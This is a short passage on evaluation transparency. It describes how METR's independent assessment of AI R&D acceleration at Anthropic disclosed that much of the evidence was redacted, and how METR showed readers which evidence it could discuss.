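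Readers also need to know when evidence is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence, but they can see how much of the conclusion depends on trusting METR.
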